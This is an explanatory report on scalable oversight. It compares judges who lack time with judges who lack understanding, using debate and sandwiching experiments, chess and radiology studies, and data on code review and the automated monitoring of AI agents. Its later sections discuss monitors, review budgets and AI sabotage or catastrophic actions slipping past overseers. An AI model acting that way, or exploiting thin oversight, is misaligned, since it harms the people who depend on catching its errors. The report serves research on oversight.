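# Time gaps and capability gaps between human overseers and AI models

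## What is the difference between too little time and too little understanding?

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that do a task better than their supervisors can. The problem arises because language models learn partly from human ratings of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the ratings help only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The overseer, or judge, is whoever has to decide whether the model's output is good. In most proposals the overseer is a person, though many experiments use a weaker AI model as a stand-in.

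A judge can fail because they lack the time to work out the answer, or because they lack a concept, skill or body of knowledge that the task needs. In the second case, looking longer doesn't help. Researchers often limit a judge's time, for example by allowing five minutes for questions about a long story, when they want to study a shortage of understanding. In the situation they want to learn about, a person faces a system that understands things the person does not. It is far from clear that results with a *hurried judge* carry over to an *outmatched judge*, and finding out requires first specifying exactly how the two differ.

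### From a shortage of time to a shortage of skill

The term "scalable oversight" originally described a shortage of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where designers know what they want, or at least have a way of evaluating it, but can't evaluate it very often. The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would aim for whatever would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under the rug. The user understands enough to judge the work and, with a few hours to spare, would find the mess. The paper therefore suggests ways to make better use of limited attention, such as letting the robot pick which of its attempts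 a person should look at.

By 2022 the emphasis had moved from reviewers' time to their understanding. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, including systems with important knowledge that people lack. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that lack of time will become a problem first, because the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

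Other papers group the two together. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, refers to supervision that is scarce, limited or less capable than the system under supervision. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, distinguishes them more clearly. It describes some outputs that an evaluator could check in principle, but only after extensive research that is not feasible in practice, and others on which people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and extended time.

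### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is hard to study. Bowman and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities, so techniques built for systems that did were often unnecessary and cumbersome on the models available. Also, nobody can tell whether the oversight worked without knowing whether the model's answer is right, and this problem gets worse as models improve.

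*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an approach called "sandwiching": choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In Cotra's examples, people who can't code supervise a model that writes short programs, people who know very little economics or physics supervise a model that answers long questions in those subjects, and people who are fluent in only one of English and French supervise a model that translates between them, perhaps with only a dictionary to help. Her motivating case was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that seemed to have learned more about illness than strangers on Reddit but had no particular tendency to give the best advice it could.

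All of these judges lack knowledge or skill. None of them is up against a clock.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with fixed roles. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack something crucial. They may use the model however they like but may not use any help from experts, including books and other existing written material. Experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they assess how well the non-experts did. Researchers then adjust the oversight technique and run the cycle again. They hope to find a technique so dependable that the non-experts get it right the first time, because no expert will be able to assess the results once a system outperforms every human expert.

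Their own first experiment was a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key took the place of the experts. (People with the model's help did better than either the people or the model alone.)

### Four ways to weaken a judge

The design needs a judge who is worse at the task than the model, and researchers have found four ways to get one.

Researchers can limit the judge's time. Bowman and colleagues did this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Such a story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but their participants had only five minutes.

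Researchers can handicap a judge by hiding evidence. In much of the work on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, only the debaters can see the passage that contains the answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) includes such a task among several others. The judge in that task has an *information gap*, a shortfall that would disappear if someone gave the judge the passage.

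Researchers can pick judges who know less. For their other task, Bowman and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of questions largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions draw on knowledge that most people don't have.

Researchers can also choose judges who are less capable than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges and stronger ones as debaters, on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses weak-to-strong generalization as a related line of work. It has the same kind of gap but involves no debate. Researchers fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weak one and test whether the strong model outperforms the weak one.

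In practice these handicaps overlap. A weaker model usually knows less and also reasons worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that an experimental gap should ideally span several capabilities, not rest on hidden information alone, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge all at once. The same handicap can also affect some people more than others. One of the five people on the timed QuALITY task answered 89% of the questions correctly without help, against 49% for the other four. Bowman and colleagues left that person out of their results because the five-minute limit evidently wasn't much of a restriction.

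Experimenters can handicap a judge by limiting their time or their knowledge. An earlier debate paper, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), describes two kinds of text that make questions hard for people to answer. Dense technical text requires expert knowledge, while long text contains the answer but takes significant time to search. The experiment used long text. Writers who had read a whole story argued for the right answer or a wrong one, and judges had 90 seconds with the story and the arguments before choosing. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

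Long text is convenient for experiments because any fluent reader can confirm the right answer in half an hour, so experimenters don't have to pay an expert. Parrish and colleagues presented long text as a case study and admitted that the time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked. They did not claim that their results would hold for technical text.

Each case now has a standard dataset: QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, for too little time, and GPQA for too little understanding. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that its makers describe as "Google-proof". *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, lists both datasets as commonly used in oversight experiments. Both come under the heading of scalable oversight, though extra time would help someone reading the stories much more than it would help a non-expert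 answering the chemistry questions.

### Accuracy as a curve

That last difference can be made exact by asking how a judge's accuracy changes as the time limit moves. Psychologists have a well-worn tool for this. In 1977 Wayne Wickelgren argued that measuring people's speed and accuracy at a single setting is a poor substitute for tracing the whole curve of accuracy against time. As *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* summarises his case, a typical curve has three parts: a delay during which people do no better than chance, a steep rise, and a ceiling beyond which extra time brings nothing. The usual equation, which *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* applies to judgements about sentences, is

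d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

Here d′ measures how well a person tells acceptable items from unacceptable ones, with 0 for pure guessing. The delay δ and the rate of the climb β together describe how fast the person is, and the ceiling λ describes how accurate they end up.

Two people can need different amounts of time for a task and still be equally capable of it. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes an experiment that he and Engle published in 2007. People with high and low working memory capacity had to name the middle letter in a string such as HHSHH, under deadlines that ran from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the confusing strings, both groups began at about chance and levelled off at about the same accuracy, but the high-capacity group got there faster. An experimenter who had used a single middling deadline would have found one group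 better than the other, and could not have known whether the slower group would catch up with more time. Heitz makes the general point that an average at one setting describes performance only at that setting.

Researchers can also estimate the ceiling for an individual. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* reports that David Lohman fitted the curve to test data and obtained a growth rate and an upper limit for each person. It also warns against confusing the time a person has with the time a person takes. Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between their workers' average time spent and their accuracy, but because of this distinction, that result is weak evidence of how a longer limit would have affected any worker's accuracy.

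On this curve, a *time gap* is the difference between the accuracy a judge reaches within the time limit and the judge's own *accuracy ceiling*. The judge would close it without help if given more time. A *capability gap* is the difference between that ceiling and the accuracy the task requires, and it remains however long the judge works.

For questions with two options, chance is 50%. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* uses a version of the curve for just this situation, but in that version everybody's accuracy eventually reaches 100%. That leaves room for time gaps and none for capability gaps. Replacing the 100 with a ceiling C that can vary from judge to judge, and dropping the starting delay to keep things simple, gives

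accuracy = 50 + (C − 50)(1 − e^(−t/T)).

T is the time a judge needs to cover about 63% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, C. In an invented example, a hurried judge is able but gets through the material slowly, with C = 94 and T = 20 minutes. An outmatched judge, with C = 60 and T = 1.5 minutes, very quickly picks up the little they can.

| Time limit | Hurried judge | Outmatched judge |
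|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52% | 55% |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 67% | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 78% | 60% |
| 60 minutes | 92% | 60% |

At five minutes, the hurried judge and the outmatched judge both score 40 points short of perfect. Time accounts for 34 of the hurried judge's missing points and capability for the other 6, while nearly all of the outmatched judge's 40 are a capability gap. At one minute, the outmatched judge scores slightly higher. A score at a single time limit is therefore no evidence of which kind of judge an experiment has produced.

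A second time limit helps if it is far enough from the first. At ten minutes the two judges differ by 7 points, and if each answers 100 questions, the standard error of that difference is also about 7 points. At sixty minutes they differ by 32 points, which is too large to miss. Parrish and colleagues compared limits that were too close together. In pilot rounds they tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found virtually no change in accuracy. This can hardly be a ceiling, though it would look like one on a graph, because the participants could have read the whole story in half an hour. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that 120 seconds may still have been too short.

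The formula is only an illustration. One of the laboratory studies above set a deadline of 700 milliseconds, and another set one of about four seconds. Reading a story or checking a proof takes minutes or hours, and over that time accuracy may well rise in jumps, or fall when the judge gets tired. The argument requires only that one judge's accuracy is still rising at the time limit while another's has stopped rising.

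Hidden evidence also produces a flat curve of accuracy against time, since a judge who can't see the passage won't learn what it says by thinking for an hour. The experimenter has to hand over the evidence to tell this judge from an outmatched one. If accuracy jumps, the judge had an information gap, whereas a layman given a page of organic chemistry will mostly do no better than before.

### What the ceiling depends on

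A person's 60% ceiling depends on what counts as time on the task, so it can change. In this respect, the things a judge may lack fall into three grades.

A judge can look up some missing facts in minutes. Suppose an English speaker who knows no French is checking a translation, as in Cotra's example, and the only obstacle is one unfamiliar noun. Looking it up in a dictionary takes a minute, so the missing word is a time gap. If the experiment forbids dictionaries, extra time won't help, and the same missing word becomes a capability gap. The sandwiching rule against using existing written material has this effect. "Google-proof" questions like those in GPQA are instead designed so that looking things up helps as little as possible, which leaves gaps that are harder to fill.

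Other things, such as fluent French or graduate physics, take years to learn. A dictionary won't give someone the fluency to notice that a correct French sentence sounds like a legal notice. Years of study raise a person's ceiling, but an extra hour, day or week on the question leaves it about where it was. By the definition above, this is a capability gap, even though people close such gaps all the time by going to university. Even if every human shortfall is ultimately a shortage of time, if we count the time needed to learn, it doesn't follow that a judge with a five-minute limit behaves like a judge who never studied the subject.

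Time spent learning a subject, unlike time spent checking an answer, can also be spread over many answers. No one takes a physics degree to check a single answer, but an organisation might well train or hire a physicist to check ten thousand, as long as they all require the same physics.

Finally, there may be things no human could learn in any number of years, though people dispute whether any exist. Cotra mentions AlphaGoZero, a program that plays the board game Go and probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. With enough study, though, those players might have learned to recognise them. Sandwiching can't be used to study a limit that all humans share, because the experts who mark the work would have it too. An experimenter would need a task that can be scored without expert judgement, as a game of Go can be by who wins.

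## Does a hurried expert make the same mistakes as a novice?

If a time limit could simulate lower ability, an expert in a hurry would make the same mistakes as a novice with plenty of time. Psychologists can test this on people, and studies of chess players and radiologists come close to doing so. Hurry might lower an expert's score to a weaker person's level, and it might also make the expert get the same questions wrong in the same way. An experiment that records only scores can test only the first of these predictions.

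### Speed tests and power tests

Test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with exams and other mental tests, distinguishes speed tests from power tests. A pure *speed test* consists of questions so easy that anyone would eventually get them right, such as crossing out every "e" on a page. The score is how far the person gets before time runs out. A pure *power test* has no time limit and its questions get steadily harder, so the score depends on how difficult a question the person can answer. Most exams are a mixture, because they contain hard questions and some candidates don't reach the end.

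Suppose two people both score 24 on a 40-question test of mixed difficulty. One answered the first 24 questions correctly and then ran out of time. The other finished early and got 16 wrong, most of them the hardest ones. With another hour, the first might get nearly full marks, while the second would gain very little. Their answer sheets are easy to tell apart because the first person left 16 blanks. It is harder when everyone has to choose an answer, as judges in oversight experiments usually do, because the hurried person has to guess instead. Even then, the hurried person's errors are spread over the questions they didn't get to, hard or easy, while the weaker person's cluster on the hard questions and often on the same tempting wrong option.

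Timed and untimed tests rank people similarly when the quicker people are also the more able ones. In Heitz and Engle's letter-naming experiment, two groups differed in accuracy under a short deadline but were about equally accurate with more time. In chess, the players who do well at speed are mostly the stronger players. Blitz players have about five minutes for a whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Across three sets of blitz tournaments, results at that speed accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

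### Chess at speed

In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) studied chess results both in online games between players of various strengths and in world championship matches. In both settings, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits got shorter. Hurry therefore seems to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker players, without coming close to closing it.

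In those games both players were short of time. Imitating a weaker player would mean hurrying only the stronger one, which is roughly what happens in a simultaneous exhibition, where one person plays several opponents at once. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon analysed matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, took on between four and eight members of a national team. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003) adds four more matches and gives a corrected median performance for Kasparov of 2682 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The middle half of his match performances spanned about 200 points.

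Gobet and Simon considered the loss of strength small. Van Harreveld and colleagues doubted that Kasparov would have agreed, since a drop of 100 points would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. The drop is noticeable, because a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. But the tenth-best player in the world is still far stronger than a novice. Judged only by results, a hurried Kasparov was about as good as a typical entrant at the 1996 Monaco tournament, an annual event for elite grandmasters, where the average rating was 2684.

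Match results don't show what kind of mistakes he made. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) came closer by counting errors. They compared six years of grandmasters' rapid games from Monaco, played at under 30 seconds a move on average, with slow games between the same players at about three minutes a move. A computer program counted a move as a blunder if it was at least about 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. Gobet reports their figures as 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones.

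Chabris and Hearst called this a substantial decline. Gobet replied that a 36.5% increase in blunders is not obviously large when thinking time has fallen more than sixfold, and that nobody can tell without knowing how often weaker players blunder. We would need that same rate to match a hurried grandmaster to an unhurried weaker player. He also pointed out that the program caught little besides gross tactical mistakes, although top-level games are arguably lost more through an accumulation of small errors. Such a count might completely miss a weaker player's misunderstandings.

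The blunder count also depends on the chess program used to check the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, rechecked the same Monaco tournaments with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games, though at least half of those games had no blunder by either player. In the 2002 to 2007 tournaments, the rate fell to 5.84. Jeremic, a grandmaster, and his co-authors think the players had got used to hurrying, because the World Chess Federation had shortened the time limits in most tournaments from 2000. The later entrants also had higher ratings, though the three researchers attribute this to a general rise in ratings. If practice at speed explains the drop, the same time limit can impair players of similar standard by different amounts, depending on how used they are to playing fast.

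In half the games at Monaco, the players also couldn't see the pieces and had to remember the position. Chabris and Hearst found 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves in these blindfold games, not reliably more than in rapid games with the board in view. Jeremic and colleagues found a clear difference in the later tournaments, 8.42 against 5.84, but that is still fewer than one blunder in a hundred moves. Most beginners couldn't finish a game this way, but the handicap affects grandmasters little because they can keep the position in mind.

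### What the clock takes away

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot made the most direct comparison of a hurried expert with an unhurried weaker player. He studied how chess players of different strengths thought about the same positions, and concluded that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Gobet, who recounts this, adds that de Groot's best players did not consider many more moves than the others but settled on promising ones much earlier. The comparison with Euwe is de Groot's summary, not a test score, but if it is roughly right, only a very short time limit would make Euwe play like the amateur.

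The usual explanation is that experts recognise patterns. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that years of play leave a master with a large store of familiar groups of pieces, which bring suitable moves to mind. Gobet later built a computer model of this process, called SEARCH. When the model has 150,000 stored patterns, roughly as many as a grandmaster, 85% of the moves it generates while looking ahead come from those patterns and the rest from general rules of thumb. These figures come from the model, not from measurements of people, but they suggest why a grandmaster keeps so much skill when short of time.

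Chess skill also involves calculation, not just pattern recognition. In *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004), Gobet and Campitelli gave players complex positions. The stronger players looked further ahead and did so faster, and strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies. *Searching for answers* (2023) describes an experiment with a simpler board game in which players searched deeper as they improved. Fast chess still leaves some room for calculation. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* cites a finding that people playing speed chess make most of their moves very quickly and save considerable time for the key ones.

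So hurry takes away some of what makes an expert better, mainly calculation, but leaves their knowledge of patterns. A novice with plenty of time can calculate for as long as they like but doesn't know which moves are worth calculating. A computer can make up for such ignorance by examining enormous numbers of positions, but Gobet argues that people can't, because there are too many positions and human memory and attention are too limited. A hurried grandmaster would therefore probably overlook the occasional tactic, while a patient novice would probably misjudge the position as a whole. This is an inference from how players think, not a count of their mistakes. Psychologists also know much less about how novices think, which PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* (2026) describes as still largely a mystery to researchers.

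### Half a second with a mammogram

In radiology, the skill gap is wider, between specialists and people with no medical training, and the time limits are much shorter. In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) reported that medical experts do better than chance at telling normal from abnormal images after a glimpse. The d′ values in the table, where 0 again means guessing, come from a later paper, *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021). The percentages are converted from d′, assuming that half the images are abnormal and that the reader favors neither answer.

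| Images | Viewing time | d′ | Roughly equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 250 milliseconds | about 1.0 | 69% |
| Mammograms | 500 milliseconds | 1.14 | 72% |
| Mammograms | unlimited | 1.9 | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 200 milliseconds | 1.0 | 69% |
| Chest X-rays | unlimited | 2.5 | 89% |

Experts keep a good part of their advantage over guessing when they have only a quarter of a second, which is barely enough time to move their eyes. In the earlier studies, untrained people could not tell normal mammograms from abnormal ones even with half a second.

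Raat and colleagues tested whether untrained people would judge mammograms better with unlimited viewing time. Sixteen radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second, and eleven others looked for as long as they liked. Twenty-three psychology undergraduates viewed mammograms both ways, in separate sessions, after a short presentation on how mammograms work and the common signs of abnormality. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the woman was to have breast cancer or soon develop it. The radiologists did better than the students, and unlimited viewing made no consistent difference to either group.

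So more time did not make up for the students' lack of training. But the experiment is a weaker test of this than it sounds, because people in the untimed sessions were told to go by their first impression and not to search the image. That is presumably why the radiologists didn't improve either. A student with an afternoon to search freely might have learned to spot some of the cancers. Also, the radiologists in the timed version saw both breasts on screen, while a different group in the untimed version saw only one.

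In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists and untrained viewers looked for small nodules in X-rays shown for 200 milliseconds. Radiologists detected 64% of the nodules and untrained viewers 49%, and both groups did better than chance. A separate measure showed that a nodule drew the radiologists' attention to its location even when it was irrelevant to their task, but had no such effect on the untrained viewers. An experimenter could probably have made the scores equal by giving the untrained group easier nodules, but equal scores would not have meant that the two groups were seeing the same things.

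Hurried radiologists also pick up things that careful ones miss. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 radiologists brief glimpses of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Other radiologists had reported those mammograms as normal, and some contained no visible sign of cancer even in hindsight. The 23 radiologists could still detect, at better than chance, that something was wrong. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) compared glimpses with normal reading on 60 difficult cases and concluded that the glimpse adds something to detailed inspection. If so, hurrying doesn't simply remove some of a radiologist's correct answers, much less make the radiologist equivalent to a medical student.

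These impressions are faint, and the same radiologist may not form them twice. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated mammograms on two occasions after half-second glimpses. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0.75 counts as good, no radiologist's two sets of ratings reached 0.75, and agreement between radiologists was only 0.31. Many of a hurried expert's errors are therefore erratic, and averaging several glimpses or several experts should remove some of them. Averaging would not remove an error that came from a shared misconception, and untrained judges might well share one about what a tumour looks like.

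### Equal scores and larger gaps

There is good evidence that hurry lowers an expert's score, sometimes to the level of a somewhat less skilled expert. None of it shows a time limit reducing an expert to a novice's level, though a limit too short to see anything presumably would. There is much less evidence on whether hurried experts make the same errors as less skilled people, and most of it suggests they don't.

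None of the chess and radiology studies above compares individual mistakes, so the claim about errors rests on indirect evidence. A psychologist could make this comparison by giving club players an hour on each of a hundred chess positions, then shortening grandmasters' time until they got the same number right. If a time limit simulated lower ability, the two groups would fail on the same positions and choose similar wrong moves.

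There is also a question about how far any of this generalises. A grandmaster and a beginner have the same kind of brain and look at the same board, and the psychology student could become a radiologist. The gap between people and a much more capable AI system may be nothing like that, in which case studies of human experts might say little about it. (On the other hand, grandmasters have managed to learn some ideas from a chess program stronger than any of them, so even that gap isn't entirely foreign.)

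I think this objection makes the time limit look worse, not better.

If a time limit can't reproduce a small gap in skill, it is unlikely to reproduce a large one. A hurried Kasparov passably imitated another elite grandmaster, at least in his results, and the two probably knew nearly all the same chess. Hurrying a radiologist did not work well as a way to imitate a student who knew almost no radiology. Two cases from different fields can't establish a trend, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a time limit doesn't remove an expert's knowledge, so the more a gap consists of knowledge, the worse a time limit imitates it. A time limit would better imitate the gap between humans and advanced AI systems if the systems' advantage turned out to lie mostly in how much thinking they can do.

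## Why might the gap be mainly one of time?

If the people who oversee AI systems will mostly be experts with little time, an experiment that limits an expert judge's time would reproduce their real situation. It would then matter less that a time limit is a poor way to make an expert perform like a novice, because the experiment would not need to simulate a lack of knowledge.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argued for a similar view in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (July 2024). He wrote that people discussing scalable oversight mostly describe an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans can't understand. He agrees that oversight methods should help in that situation, but he thinks their more central use is where people could understand each action if they could spare the time.

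### Too many actions to check

AI models take many actions, and somebody has to assess them, either to train the model or to stop a catastrophic action before it does harm. According to Shlegeris, people would eventually understand any action if they spent long enough investigating it. A company can't spend that long on every action, so it has to set a budget for each, such as a fixed number of minutes of a reviewer's time. The budget determines how subtle a problem can be before reviewers miss it. The main job of an oversight method is therefore to let people review actions well on a smaller budget.

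In the comments, a reader asked what it would mean to understand a single action, since a left turn by a maze-solving program makes little sense apart from the rest of the route. Someone replied with the example of an AI model that has to fix a bug. The model writes code, runs tests and submits the change, and a reviewer decides how good the change is and whether it does any harm, such as opening a security hole. For that, the reviewer needs to understand parts of the surrounding code, the tests and the purpose of the change, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. This makes it much easier to accept the claim that people would eventually understand the model's actions, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced.

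Shlegeris compares future overseers to researchers who write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The researchers can write jailbreaks, but each one takes quite a while, so they can't change a model and immediately test it against a new batch. He suggests that overseers will likewise be able to assess a few actions themselves, slowly and at great expense.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions may be so subtle that checking a single one would cost more than the AI project's entire budget. For those, it makes no difference whether people can't afford to understand the action or could never understand it. (This report counts both as capability gaps, since nobody could spend the time.) But he thinks that much of the risk from AI comes from the first models powerful enough to transform society, and that these won't be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that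 a project would miss a dangerous action by such a model if it spent its whole budget on checking that action, but very plausible that a reviewer with an ordinary budget would miss it.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, endorsed "the quantitative story" in a comment. He said its purest form is theoretical work on debate, in which the judge lacks only time. He also mentioned that once the theory includes more than a lack of time, it faces the difficulty of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard for even the debaters to find.

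### Twenty reviewers and a thousand actions

Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each spend 6 hours a day checking a model that takes 1,000 important actions a day. They have 120 hours between them, or 7.2 minutes per action. If a sound review takes 3 hours, they can properly review only 40 actions a day, or 4%. The company could close the gap without the reviewers needing to understand anything new, either by hiring another 480 reviewers or by finding a method that makes reviews 25 times faster.

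The argument is about actions that are too subtle for the team to assess within its daily budget but not too subtle to assess with the whole project's time. That range is very wide, because over 250 working days the team has 30,000 hours, which is 250,000 times the 7.2 minutes available for a single action. A company wouldn't spend a year on one change to its code, but it might well spend a week on one that looked suspicious.

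The team also has to choose between many quick reviews and a few careful ones. Take a reviewer on the accuracy curve from earlier, with a ceiling of 94% and a T of 60 minutes. This reviewer is right about 92% of the time after 3 hours, but only 55% of the time after 7.2 minutes, which is barely better than tossing a coin. The team has time for 40 of the longer reviews a day or 1,000 of the shorter ones. Even 55% is too high, because the formula leaves out the starting delay. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to work out what a piece of code is for, all 1,000 verdicts are guesses.

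Hiring more reviewers helps with some shortages of time more than others. Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput, where a team can't produce enough reviews for its budget, from high latency, where the reviews arrive too late. More reviewers can produce more reviews, but a 3-hour review still takes about 3 hours unless several people can share it. Late reviews are a problem if an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, has to wait for permission before taking a risky step. They also make training less effective when a model is learning from feedback as it works.

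### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Whether the team should prefer a few careful reviews or many quick ones depends on what the reviews are for. To stop a catastrophic action, somebody has to check that action, and careful reviews of 40 others won't help. In training, though, the model can generalise from its examples, so a few good labels (the reviewer's outputs, such as scores or verdicts of right or wrong) may be worth more than many poor ones. Shlegeris wanted research on this trade-off and on how it changes with model size. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to collect far fewer labels than they do now and spend much more on each.

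In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained Llama-3 8B, a language model, on two-option versions of standard language tests. Correct labels cost an imaginary $1 each, and weak labels, which came from a model about a sixteenth of the size, cost 10 cents. The researchers trained Llama first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. The table gives averages over three of the tests.

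| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, and with a large one, only strong labels. In between, the model did better with some of each.

Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, reached 92% with ten. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence on size weak, and OpenAI's training service may have helped in ways they couldn't see. If the pattern holds, the team of 20 could produce enough labels for some kinds of training in a day, at 3 hours per label.

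However, the experiment assumes that good labels can be bought. The correct labels came from the tests' answer keys. The weak ones came from a small model that had already trained on 8,000 correct examples, so its errors probably came more from limited ability than from haste. An employer can improve a hurried reviewer's labels by paying for more hours, but if the reviewer is outmatched, nobody can buy the labels in the last row of the table, so there is no choice to make between quantity and quality.

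### A company that doubled its output

In 2024 a large increase in AI actions was mostly a prediction. By 2026 researchers could observe it in software companies, where programmers submit proposed changes, called pull requests, for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

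The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
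|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks very much like a fixed amount of attention spread over more work, rather than a decline in the engineers' ability to understand code.

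Still, a reviewer who approves code without comment may have been satisfied, too short of time to look properly, or unable to follow the code. To find out, the company would have to give some reviewers several times as long and see whether they caught more. Shlegeris proposed research of this kind, on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, and suggested starting with audits of code for hidden backdoors.

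The thinner reviews did not cause any obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes stayed flat. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and outages and are little help in judging how easy the code will be to maintain. These measures are also a poor guide to sabotage, since nobody reverses a change whose flaw they haven't noticed. The company adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending on them, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

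Publicly visible code shows a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI authorship. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this difference vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%, so this group's review rate was already unusually low before the agents arrived.

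### Thirty thousand agents

The numbers are much larger inside a leading AI company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000.

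If people had spent ten seconds on each of a billion decisions, they would have needed about 2.8 million hours, which is a month's work for 22,000 reviewers at 6 hours a day. Most of the decisions were presumably trivial, such as opening a file. But even if only one in a thousand deserved a 3-hour review, those million reviews would have taken 3 million hours.

Anthropic automates nearly all of this checking. A second automated system examines what agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human. At 3 hours each, they would take the team of 20 about a working day, so human time is not especially scarce at this last stage. The result depends on whether the automated systems choose the right 50, and that depends partly on how much those systems understand. An organisation can solve its shortage of human time this way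 and still have a capability gap, now between the agents and the AI models that check them.

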